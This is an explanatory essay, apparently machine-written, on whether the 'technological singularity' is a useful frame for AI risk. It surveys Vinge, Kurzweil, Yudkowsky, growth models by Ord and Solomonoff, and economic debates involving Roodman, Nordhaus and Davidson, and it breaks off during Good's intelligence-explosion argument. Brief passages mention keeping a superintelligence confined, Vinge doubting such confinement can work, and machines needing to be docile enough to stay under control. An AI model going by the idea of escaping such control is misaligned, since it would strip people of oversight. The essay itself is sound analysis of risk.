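# Is the technological singularity a useful way to think about transformative AI and existential risk?

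## What "technological singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technological change would be too fast or too profound for past trends and human understanding to be much use as guides. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. The term comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. For example, the value of 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where, according to a Stephen Hawking line quoted by the Long Now Foundation, the laws of science and the ability to predict break down. People have since used the word for both runaway growth and unpredictability, sometimes together.

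In discussions of AI, "technological singularity" usually refers to several claims at once: that growth will become explosive, that AI will cause this by building better AI, that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards, and that the transition will determine whether humanity survives. One can believe any of these and doubt the rest. For example, growth could explode in a foreseeable way, or slow change could still lead to a future nobody can foresee. So anyone asking whether the singularity is a good way to think about the dangers of AI first has to specify which of these claims they mean.

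### Von Neumann and Vinge

Accounts of the term usually start with a 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. In the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

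Later writers often treat this as von Neumann's prediction, but Ulam put it in his own words, without quotation marks, and did not record which of them supplied the term. Just before it, he quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and its curiosity about science might cease. That passage is about what people may come to value and does not mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" also has an exact meaning in mathematics. Near such a point, a function repeatedly comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. Nobody can now say whether either man meant the phrase that exactly. If they did, it suggests a future that could go anywhere rather than one of runaway growth.

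The modern use of the term comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the magazine *Omni* from January 1983 as his first attempt at the subject in print. In that piece, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write.

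Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the idea into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity, and he described four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might join so closely with their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He reasoned that once something smarter than people drives progress, progress will speed up and will include the creation of still smarter things on a still shorter timescale. The British statistician I. J. Good had already argued this for machines in 1965, under the name "intelligence explosion". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before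 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, but for Vinge the superhuman mind is the essence of the singularity. He also described a future in which no such mind appears. Perhaps brains compute far more than most researchers assume. Then, early in the twenty-first century, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. People own very powerful machines, but none ever "wakes up", and the period looks like a golden age and is also the end of progress. That could be an enormous technological boom, but it would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition. Rapid economic growth is therefore not by itself a sign that the singularity, as he defined it, is near.

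### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

The version that reached the largest audience comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for work on speech and text recognition. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He defined it by the pace of change, while Vinge had required the arrival of a new kind of mind. In Kurzweil's version, machines do not leave people behind, because people merge with their technology until no difference between human and machine remains.

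Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which technological progress feeds back on itself. Engineers use one generation of computers to design the next, so each step makes the following step easier. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people also put more resources into improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil estimated that the general pace of innovation, his "paradigm-shift rate", doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year.

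From the doubling per decade, Kurzweil derived his famous estimate that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate in 2000 is 1 and each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or about 20 years of progress, which is also Kurzweil's number. The twenty-first comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. (A smooth curve instead of steps gives about 14,800.) The second total is about a thousand times the first because the rate doubles ten times in a century. The estimate therefore depends on the premise that the rate of innovation doubles each decade, which is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of innovation.

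Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall near a straight line. The gap between the first life and cells was two billion years, while the gap between the personal computer and the Web was fourteen years. To address the possible objection that he had picked milestones to fit the trend, he also plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern.

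I would not give that reply much weight, or rather, nobody should who has compiled such a list.

 

People who make lists of this kind remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so all fifteen lists can share the same bias. Also, on a line like Kurzweil's, each gap between milestones is a roughly constant fraction of the time left until "the present", so the milestones crowd together near whatever date the author draws the chart. Someone who drew it in 1900 might well have found them crowding together near 1900.

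Kurzweil states that nothing in his account becomes infinite. Growth only looks vertical to an unenhanced human. His Singularity is therefore not a mathematical singularity as growth models use the term, which is a finite time at which the modelled quantity goes to infinity. The exponential curve alone cannot date his Singularity, because it looks the same everywhere once rescaled, and the position of the "knee" where he says growth turns explosive depends on the choice of axis.

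In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects the Singularity around 2045. He now emphasizes the merger, describing the Singularity as the event in which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and multiply their intelligence millions of times. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page of notes on his forecasts, leaves open whether the word refers to a period, an event or neither. Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor for present-day minds being unable to comprehend such a radical shift. But he also says people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, which undercuts much of what the metaphor suggests.

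The sequel also allows a partial check of the law. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out, which is one doubling roughly every sixteen months. In 2005 he gave a round figure of one doubling a year for information technology in general, which would have produced a factor of about 260,000 over the same eighteen years. The exponential trend has therefore continued, but at a slower pace than he gave, and these figures do not support the further claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

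### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, tried to sort them out. In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he co-founded, he distinguished three schools of thought. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its members argue that each technological advance helps produce the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future, even though people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. The strong version of this view holds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

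Vinge represents the event horizon view, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything people know. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a smarter-than-human mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

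Good and Yudkowsky argue for the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, they say, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and capability rises rapidly to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

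A person can consistently hold all three core claims. Technology accelerates, at some point it produces minds better than ours, those minds improve themselves, and the result is very strange. The strong versions of these claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event horizon claim is right, the forecast is worthless because it amounts to a guess about what minds beyond ours will do. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, the forecast is too low because designers who think at the speed of electronics will outpace the old trend. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims are also in tension with each other. Predicting superintelligence soon after minds begin improving themselves is a prediction about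 what lies beyond the horizon, although a generous reader might allow a prediction as vague as "it will be extremely capable".

Evidence for one of these three theses may not support the others. Decades of smooth data on computer chips support accelerating change, but they give no particular reason to expect a sudden explosion and hardly bear on whether the future is predictable. A writer who presents such data as proof that "the singularity" is coming has confused one thesis with another. Yudkowsky complained about this habit of mixing the three together, calling the result "Singularity paste".

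### Neighbouring terms

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, uses the related term *takeoff* for the transition to superintelligence. A takeoff is "hard" if it is quick and sudden, and "soft" if it is gradual. It is easy to confuse takeoff with the intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff, in which growth is continuous and eventually becomes very fast. A hard takeoff could also happen without a self-improving machine, if human engineers stumbled on a large enough advance themselves.

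Discussions of AI and catastrophe also use the terms *transformative AI*, which describes an effect, and *superintelligence*, which describes a capability. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses superintelligence to mean an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Vinge had earlier distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is human-like but runs very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is better in some deeper way. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight.

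*Existential catastrophe*, also Bostrom's term, refers to an outcome in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. It includes futures in which nobody dies early, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation can overthrow.

Each of these can occur without the other two. Companies could run millions of AI systems, all about as good as a competent professional and none better than the best people, and have them take over most office and laboratory work. The economy could then change as much as it did in the industrial revolution, with no superintelligence and no catastrophe. A laboratory could also build a superintelligence, keep it in a sealed room, and switch it off for good a week later, leaving the world as it was before. Vinge thought such confinement could not work in practice, and he may be right, but the case is at least coherent. Finally, an engineered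 pandemic could end humanity without any advanced AI. Kurzweil mentions a devastating pandemic as a possible existential catastrophe.

The singularity matches none of the three. Vinge's version requires superintelligence. Kurzweil's is closer to transformative AI, but adds the merger of humans and machines. Neither man made catastrophe part of the definition, though both took it seriously. Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes, and Kurzweil wrote that survival is in question if people fail to meet the challenges. Someone who expects a singularity therefore needs a separate argument to conclude that humanity is in danger.

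### Why some of its friends dropped the word

Some of the people most concerned about superintelligence have stopped using the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained that writers had used the term confusedly, in many different senses, and that it had acquired an aura of techno-utopian, almost millenarian expectation. Most of this had nothing to do with his argument, so he used the more precise term "intelligence explosion" instead.

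Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. It changed its name under an agreement with Singularity University, a private teaching institute that Kurzweil had co-founded, which took over its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names, so the change is weak evidence that anybody had lost faith in the concept. AISafety.info provides better evidence of a general shift. It describes past use of the term as inconsistent and reports that researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much.

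The word has come back into use elsewhere. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said that the world was now in the singularity and that there was no single decisive tipping point. It is hard to think of an observation that would have disproved these claims.

### Four questions for a framing

Yudkowsky's post offers a useful test for a definition, which is to ask what follows from it. He applied the test to an old document of the Extropians, a futurist movement, that defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He could find nothing that followed. He argued that a thesis needs premises and conclusions. So does a framing of risk, meaning a choice of concepts that determines which claims, causes and remedies an analyst considers. Four questions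 seem worth asking about any such framing.

A claim about the singularity is more useful if somebody can check it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his claim was useful because we can tell that it was wrong. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, by holding a text conversation that nobody can tell from a human's, can also be checked. "The future will be beyond comprehension" can't be checked unless its author adds much more detail.

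One test of the concept is whether it identifies a path to harm. The claim that governments will hand military decisions to systems that they do not understand and cannot take back control from specifies how harm would happen and to whom, so a critic can dispute each step. The claim that change will be very fast specifies neither.

People who fear the singularity in general have to decide what would count as an early sign before they can watch for it. Those who specifically fear a feedback loop in AI research already have something to track, namely how much of that research AI systems do and how much faster the work goes as a result.

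The strong event horizon claim is hard to use as a guide to action. If nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, nobody can have grounds to think one precaution taken today is better than another.

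## The mathematics of runaway growth and the economic record

Of the claims that people bundle together as "the singularity", explosive growth is the easiest to write down exactly. Let A be some measure of AI capability, and suppose the speed at which A rises depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate of change of A, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. If r is 0, A climbs in a straight line. If r is 1, A always gains the same percentage per year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

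The case r = 2 is short enough to solve by hand. Divide both sides of dA/dt = kA² by A² and integrate from time 0, when A has the value A₀, to time t. This gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, or

A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), which is 10 years if A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year. A reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An exponential that starts at the same level and the same 10% growth rate reaches only about 2.7 after 10 years.

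The timing depends heavily on how far r is above 1. At r = 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity in about fifteen years, compared with two years at r = 2.

### Why r might be above 1

Most recent attempts to apply this to AI start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which is a little ironic, because Jones's model makes explosive growth harder to get. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the adaptation. In Jones's model A is the level of technology, and

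dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, technology therefore grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones got exponential growth by letting the population, and with it the number of researchers, grow exponentially.

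Now suppose AI systems do the research. Let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power yields, and let C be the computing power available. The total labour is L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation we started with, with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies its research output by 2^λ. But the next percentage gain is also harder to find, by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling. If the two values are swapped, it falls by about 13%. Whether an explosion happens in this model depends on these two exponents, and researchers have tried to estimate both for AI research.

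Ord points out that doubling A, which measures efficiency, lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips but doesn't make any of them more intelligent. He suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as a better name for this process. The model may still work as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also spend time making their successors smarter. In Vinge's terms, though, it produces at most a weakly superhuman workforce and includes no mechanism for creating a strongly superhuman one.

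Modelling intelligence directly is hard because nobody agrees on a scale for it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' strength itself grows exponentially. Whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

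Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks the best-known measure of general AI capability is somewhat like this. That measure, from the research organisation METR, is an estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite result would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but it might still be poor at learning new things.

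### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If A grows at a rate given by the power law kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. If A instead grows at a general rate f(A), each small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level A₀ to infinity. There is a singularity if this time is finite. For example, when f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the total time is exactly 1.

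With f(A) = A log A the sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. It still grows faster than any exponential, because log A grows exponentially and A therefore grows doubly exponentially. Starting from 10 (and using natural logarithms), A passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. With growth this fast, the absence of an infinity is probably not reassuring.

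This form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slowly with the size of their community, in proportion to its logarithm. But among smooth equations, it falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. The preprint *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) had made the same distinction a year earlier, using "AI singularity" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

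After deriving the A log A case, Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and had preferred it because it avoids the infinity. According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book also derives equations that reach infinity, but Kurzweil dismisses them there because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter.

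### Loops that take time

In all of these equations, A improves continuously. A laboratory, however, has to train a model, use it to help design a successor, and train that successor before it can help with further improvements. Ord therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a series of loops, where the nth loop takes a generation time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to capability. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

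If each loop adds a finite amount, a finite number of loops adds a finite total. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many loops fit into that time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If every loop takes six months, or if no loop ever takes less than a minute, there is no mathematical singularity, however much each loop adds.

The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. Suppose the loops take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on. A million of them take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit as loops are added, so there is no singularity. If the nth loop takes 1/n² years instead, infinitely many loops fit into about 20 months. Ord concludes that once loops take time, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is the normal case rather than a curiosity.

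Ord uses two imaginary processes to show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and merely adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If A starts at 1, the first process produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and seven months before then, A is still only around 500. So knowing whether a process has a singularity is very little help in predicting how much will change in a human lifetime.

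### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The clearest case of a shrinking generation time goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years while people design them. Then AI systems take over the design work, running on the computers they design. Each doubling makes the designers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long: 2 years, then 1, then 1/2, then 1/4. The series adds up to 4 years, at which point the speed is infinite.

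Nobody can build a new generation of chips in a microsecond, so suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings now take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years and then stay at 1/4. Ten doublings, which make the computers about a thousand times as fast, take 5.25 years. At a steady two years each, they would take 20. The infinity has gone, but most of the speed-up is still there. How much of it survives depends on the floor:

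| Shortest possible doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| 3 months | 5.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 20 years | 40 years |

With a floor of a year, the AI designers save less than half the time. The practical argument is therefore mostly about the floor.

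The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that computing costs halve every four years while human computer scientists do the work, and that the halving speeds up in proportion to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. Money buys more artificial members, and once these greatly outnumber the humans, the equations behave like the r = 2 case. If one year's spending, at starting prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that money it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven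 years.

Moravec later showed that computers needn't improve exponentially for this argument to work. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the total time for all generations is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the times add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so there's no singularity.

The loops Ord lists in AI research differ enormously in length. Replacing the process that prints the finest features on chips takes decades, improving the long first stage of a model's training takes months, and rewriting a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can take seconds. The very short loops already exist, but a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon. So Ord expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through phases. Progress would start out exponential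 at human speed. The growth rate would then climb as AI took over and the loops got shorter, until progress settled into a much faster exponential when they couldn't get any shorter. Finally, progress would level off, perhaps because the hardware or training data couldn't support anything better, and possibly well below the limits of intelligence.

Ord acknowledges that no amount of data from the first few loops can settle whether an infinite series adds up to a finite total, because that depends on what happens arbitrarily far along it. He gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would stay finite forever, even though its growth looks like a run towards infinity. Near the borderline, tiny differences decide the outcome, and measurements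 of AI capability are far too noisy to pick them up. A claim that a mathematical singularity is coming is therefore much harder to check than a claim that the generation time has fallen from six months to three.

Progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast but changed nothing else about the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Ord thinks that alone could be dangerous.

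### A long record of accelerating growth

The equation with r above 1 was used to describe humanity before it was used to describe AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of world population figures and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2019, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reviews this literature and gives the most careful statistical version of the argument. The economist Michael Kremer had supplied a mechanism in 1993, along with population estimates going back a million years. In his account, more people come up with more ideas, which everyone can use, so technology improves and the land feeds more people. For most of history, extra food increased the population and barely raised incomes, so the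 larger population went on to produce still more ideas. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated that the population growth rate rises in proportion to population to the power 1.22, so each doubling of the population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3. In the notation above, r is about 2.2.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He included chance in the equation, so that an event such as an epidemic could set the economy back and change its later path. His preferred estimate of the exponent was 0.55 (r of about 1.55), so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by nearly half. Extrapolating the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never does.

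That tiny number rests on the assumption that one law governed the world economy for twelve thousand years and will keep doing so. Nearly all of the real uncertainty is about that assumption, so it would be a mistake to read the number as a forecast. Roodman calls the projection an "outside view", meaning one based on the historical record rather than the details of the present situation, and offers it for comparison with other views. He concludes that output might rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. In a fuller version of his model, which includes natural resources that people can use up, the infinities can disappear and an explosion can turn into an implosion.

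The data for most of this period are also very rough, and several different curves fit them. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee published a model with much the same feedback between population and technology as Kremer's, but its slightly different equations produce double exponentials, which never reach infinity. Ord drew the same distinction thirty-eight years later in a different field. The economist Robin Hanson instead fitted a sum of ordinary exponentials, in which farming and industry were each a new and faster mode of growth. He suggested that if there is another mode to come, the economy might double in a matter of days. On his account, growth is steady for long periods with a few big jumps, rather than accelerating smoothly towards a date, so extending the curve is not a good way to predict the next jump.

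### Why the acceleration stopped

Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for a long time. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth, on which Kremer's model depends, did not stop accelerating until around 1960. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s.

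One commenter on Roodman's blog post *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that the model's failure was no puzzle, because all models of early growth eventually stop working, and this one stopped when richer people no longer chose to have more children. That is a fair argument against extending the curve, but it also shows which part of the feedback loop broke and would need a replacement for the loop to restart.

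Roodman thinks the steady growth is the real puzzle. In standard economic models, he argues, growth is steady only if the economist assumes that something like technology or population grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy tends either to grow faster and faster or to decline. He simulated two economies with identical rules. In both, population started at 1. Technology, physical capital and education started at 0.03117 in one economy and 0.03107 in the other. The first stagnated for a very long time and then exploded around the year 1800, while the second fell into a poverty trap. The simulation shows that two centuries of steady growth are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, but it isn't evidence about actual history, since Roodman picked the numbers to make the point.

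The common objection that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker in this setting than one might expect. In Roodman's example, a stationary economy could be stable only if the exponent describing how existing technology affects new research fell below −9. He estimates that exponent at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015.

### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were about to cause explosive economic growth, some of the usual economic statistics should show signs of it. Nordhaus (2015; final version 2021) looked for those signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defined the singularity as a boundary beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy.

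In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, above all human labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the slow-growing inputs hold back the fast-growing ones, and cheap computing adds less and less. If it is above 1, computing gradually becomes the dominant input. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25, the labour force is constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. Growth speeds up and capital takes a growing share of income, although the rate of innovation never changes.

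Nordhaus derived six predictions of this kind and compared them with the data. One is that productivity growth should be rising, but it has been slowing. The same blog post counts four of the six as failures because the best estimates have the opposite sign to the one predicted. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Nordhaus's result to mean that a singularity will not come before 2100.

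The tests are good evidence that, up to the time of the study, the economy was not moving towards the kind of singularity Nordhaus modelled. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, partly because the early signs would be faint. In the textbook formula with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from a third of all income to nine tenths, effective capital per worker would have to increase almost two million times. More importantly, the elasticity depends on what machines can do. If AI systems become able to do most of the jobs that now require people, the elasticity will change, and data from before the change can do little to predict it.

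### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, took up that possibility in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defines explosive growth as an increase in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At that pace the world economy doubles every two to three years.

Davidson's main argument begins with why Kremer's mechanism stopped working. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. If the theory is right, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and it did. AI could restore this loop, because a richer world can build more AI systems even if it doesn't have more children. If the old loop produced accelerating growth,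 Davidson says, we should expect by default that the new one will too.

Davidson gets a similar answer from models that economists designed to explain the recent, steady period. In these models, output usually depends on technology, capital and labour, with diminishing returns to capital because a worker can only use so many machines. If machines can do everything workers do, the diminishing returns disappear, and in the simplest case output is Y = AK, where A is technology and K is capital. If a fixed share of output is reinvested, the growth rate of capital rises with A, so capital grows doubly exponentially even if technology improves at a modest steady rate. If the extra output also pays for more research, growth is faster still. Growth can therefore be explosive in Davidson's sense without a mathematical singularity, so the objection that output can't become infinite does not refute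 him.

Davidson's remaining argument appeals to our ignorance. Growth has sped up a great deal over history, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration. He weighs all this against a survey in which every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey designers had shown them only twentieth-century data and had not asked about AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He thinks stagnation is quite plausible too, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows.

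The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth model) reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so it might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point. If growth was 0.03% for much of history, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase is infinite. The reliable figure, he argued, is the gain of about three percentage points, and reaching 30% would require a further gain nine times as large. Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, one who dismisses 3% growth because nobody has ever seen such a jump, and another who points to an earlier tenfold rise and turns out to be right.

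Jones also considered what 30% annual growth would involve, and estimated that income would rise a thousandfold in 25 years (compounding exactly gives about 700). American income per person is now perhaps a hundred times what people need to avoid starvation, so the world would have to repeat all of economic history several times in a generation. New infrastructure takes time to build, and people who own the old infrastructure, or who have spent years learning to operate it, will try to stop its replacement. Davidson answered that some people already consume a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times the world average. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would mean 30% annual growth without any new kinds of products. This seems only partly convincing, because AI could give everyone the legal, medical and tutoring services that the rich have, but it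 could not give everyone a house in the same desirable location.

Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices collapse and its share of the economy shrinks. In 2018 one Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades with no acceleration in overall growth. Spending moves to whatever is still slow and expensive, such as travelling across town or mending a broken leg. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but putting more of them on the road wouldn't make the trip across town any faster.

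Davidson granted that effects of this kind would eventually make cheap expertise less important to the economy, but he thought incomes could rise very far first, because first-rate expertise is scarce nearly everywhere. How far they could rise depends on how much work AI still can't do. If a tenth of the work in making something takes as long as before, and nothing can replace it, then doing the other nine tenths instantly makes the whole job only ten times as fast.

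This argument is about economic output, and some of it does not carry over to AI research. A laboratory can improve its software without faster transport, so AI capabilities could in principle advance rapidly while gross world product grows at 3%. But Jones also remarked that an AI scientist who needs a bigger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for somebody to build it. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments and for the chips to run them on.

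## The argument that AI would build ever better AI

The growth models in the last section assume that more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. Good gave the original argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

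Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the line without this condition, but an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the e-book site Bookmate includes it.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so by definition it surpasses them at design. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the step needed to show that such a machine could improve on itself. Because humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than humans can, it can design something better than itself. This holds as long as "better at design" means reaching better designs, and not just reaching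 the same ones sooner.

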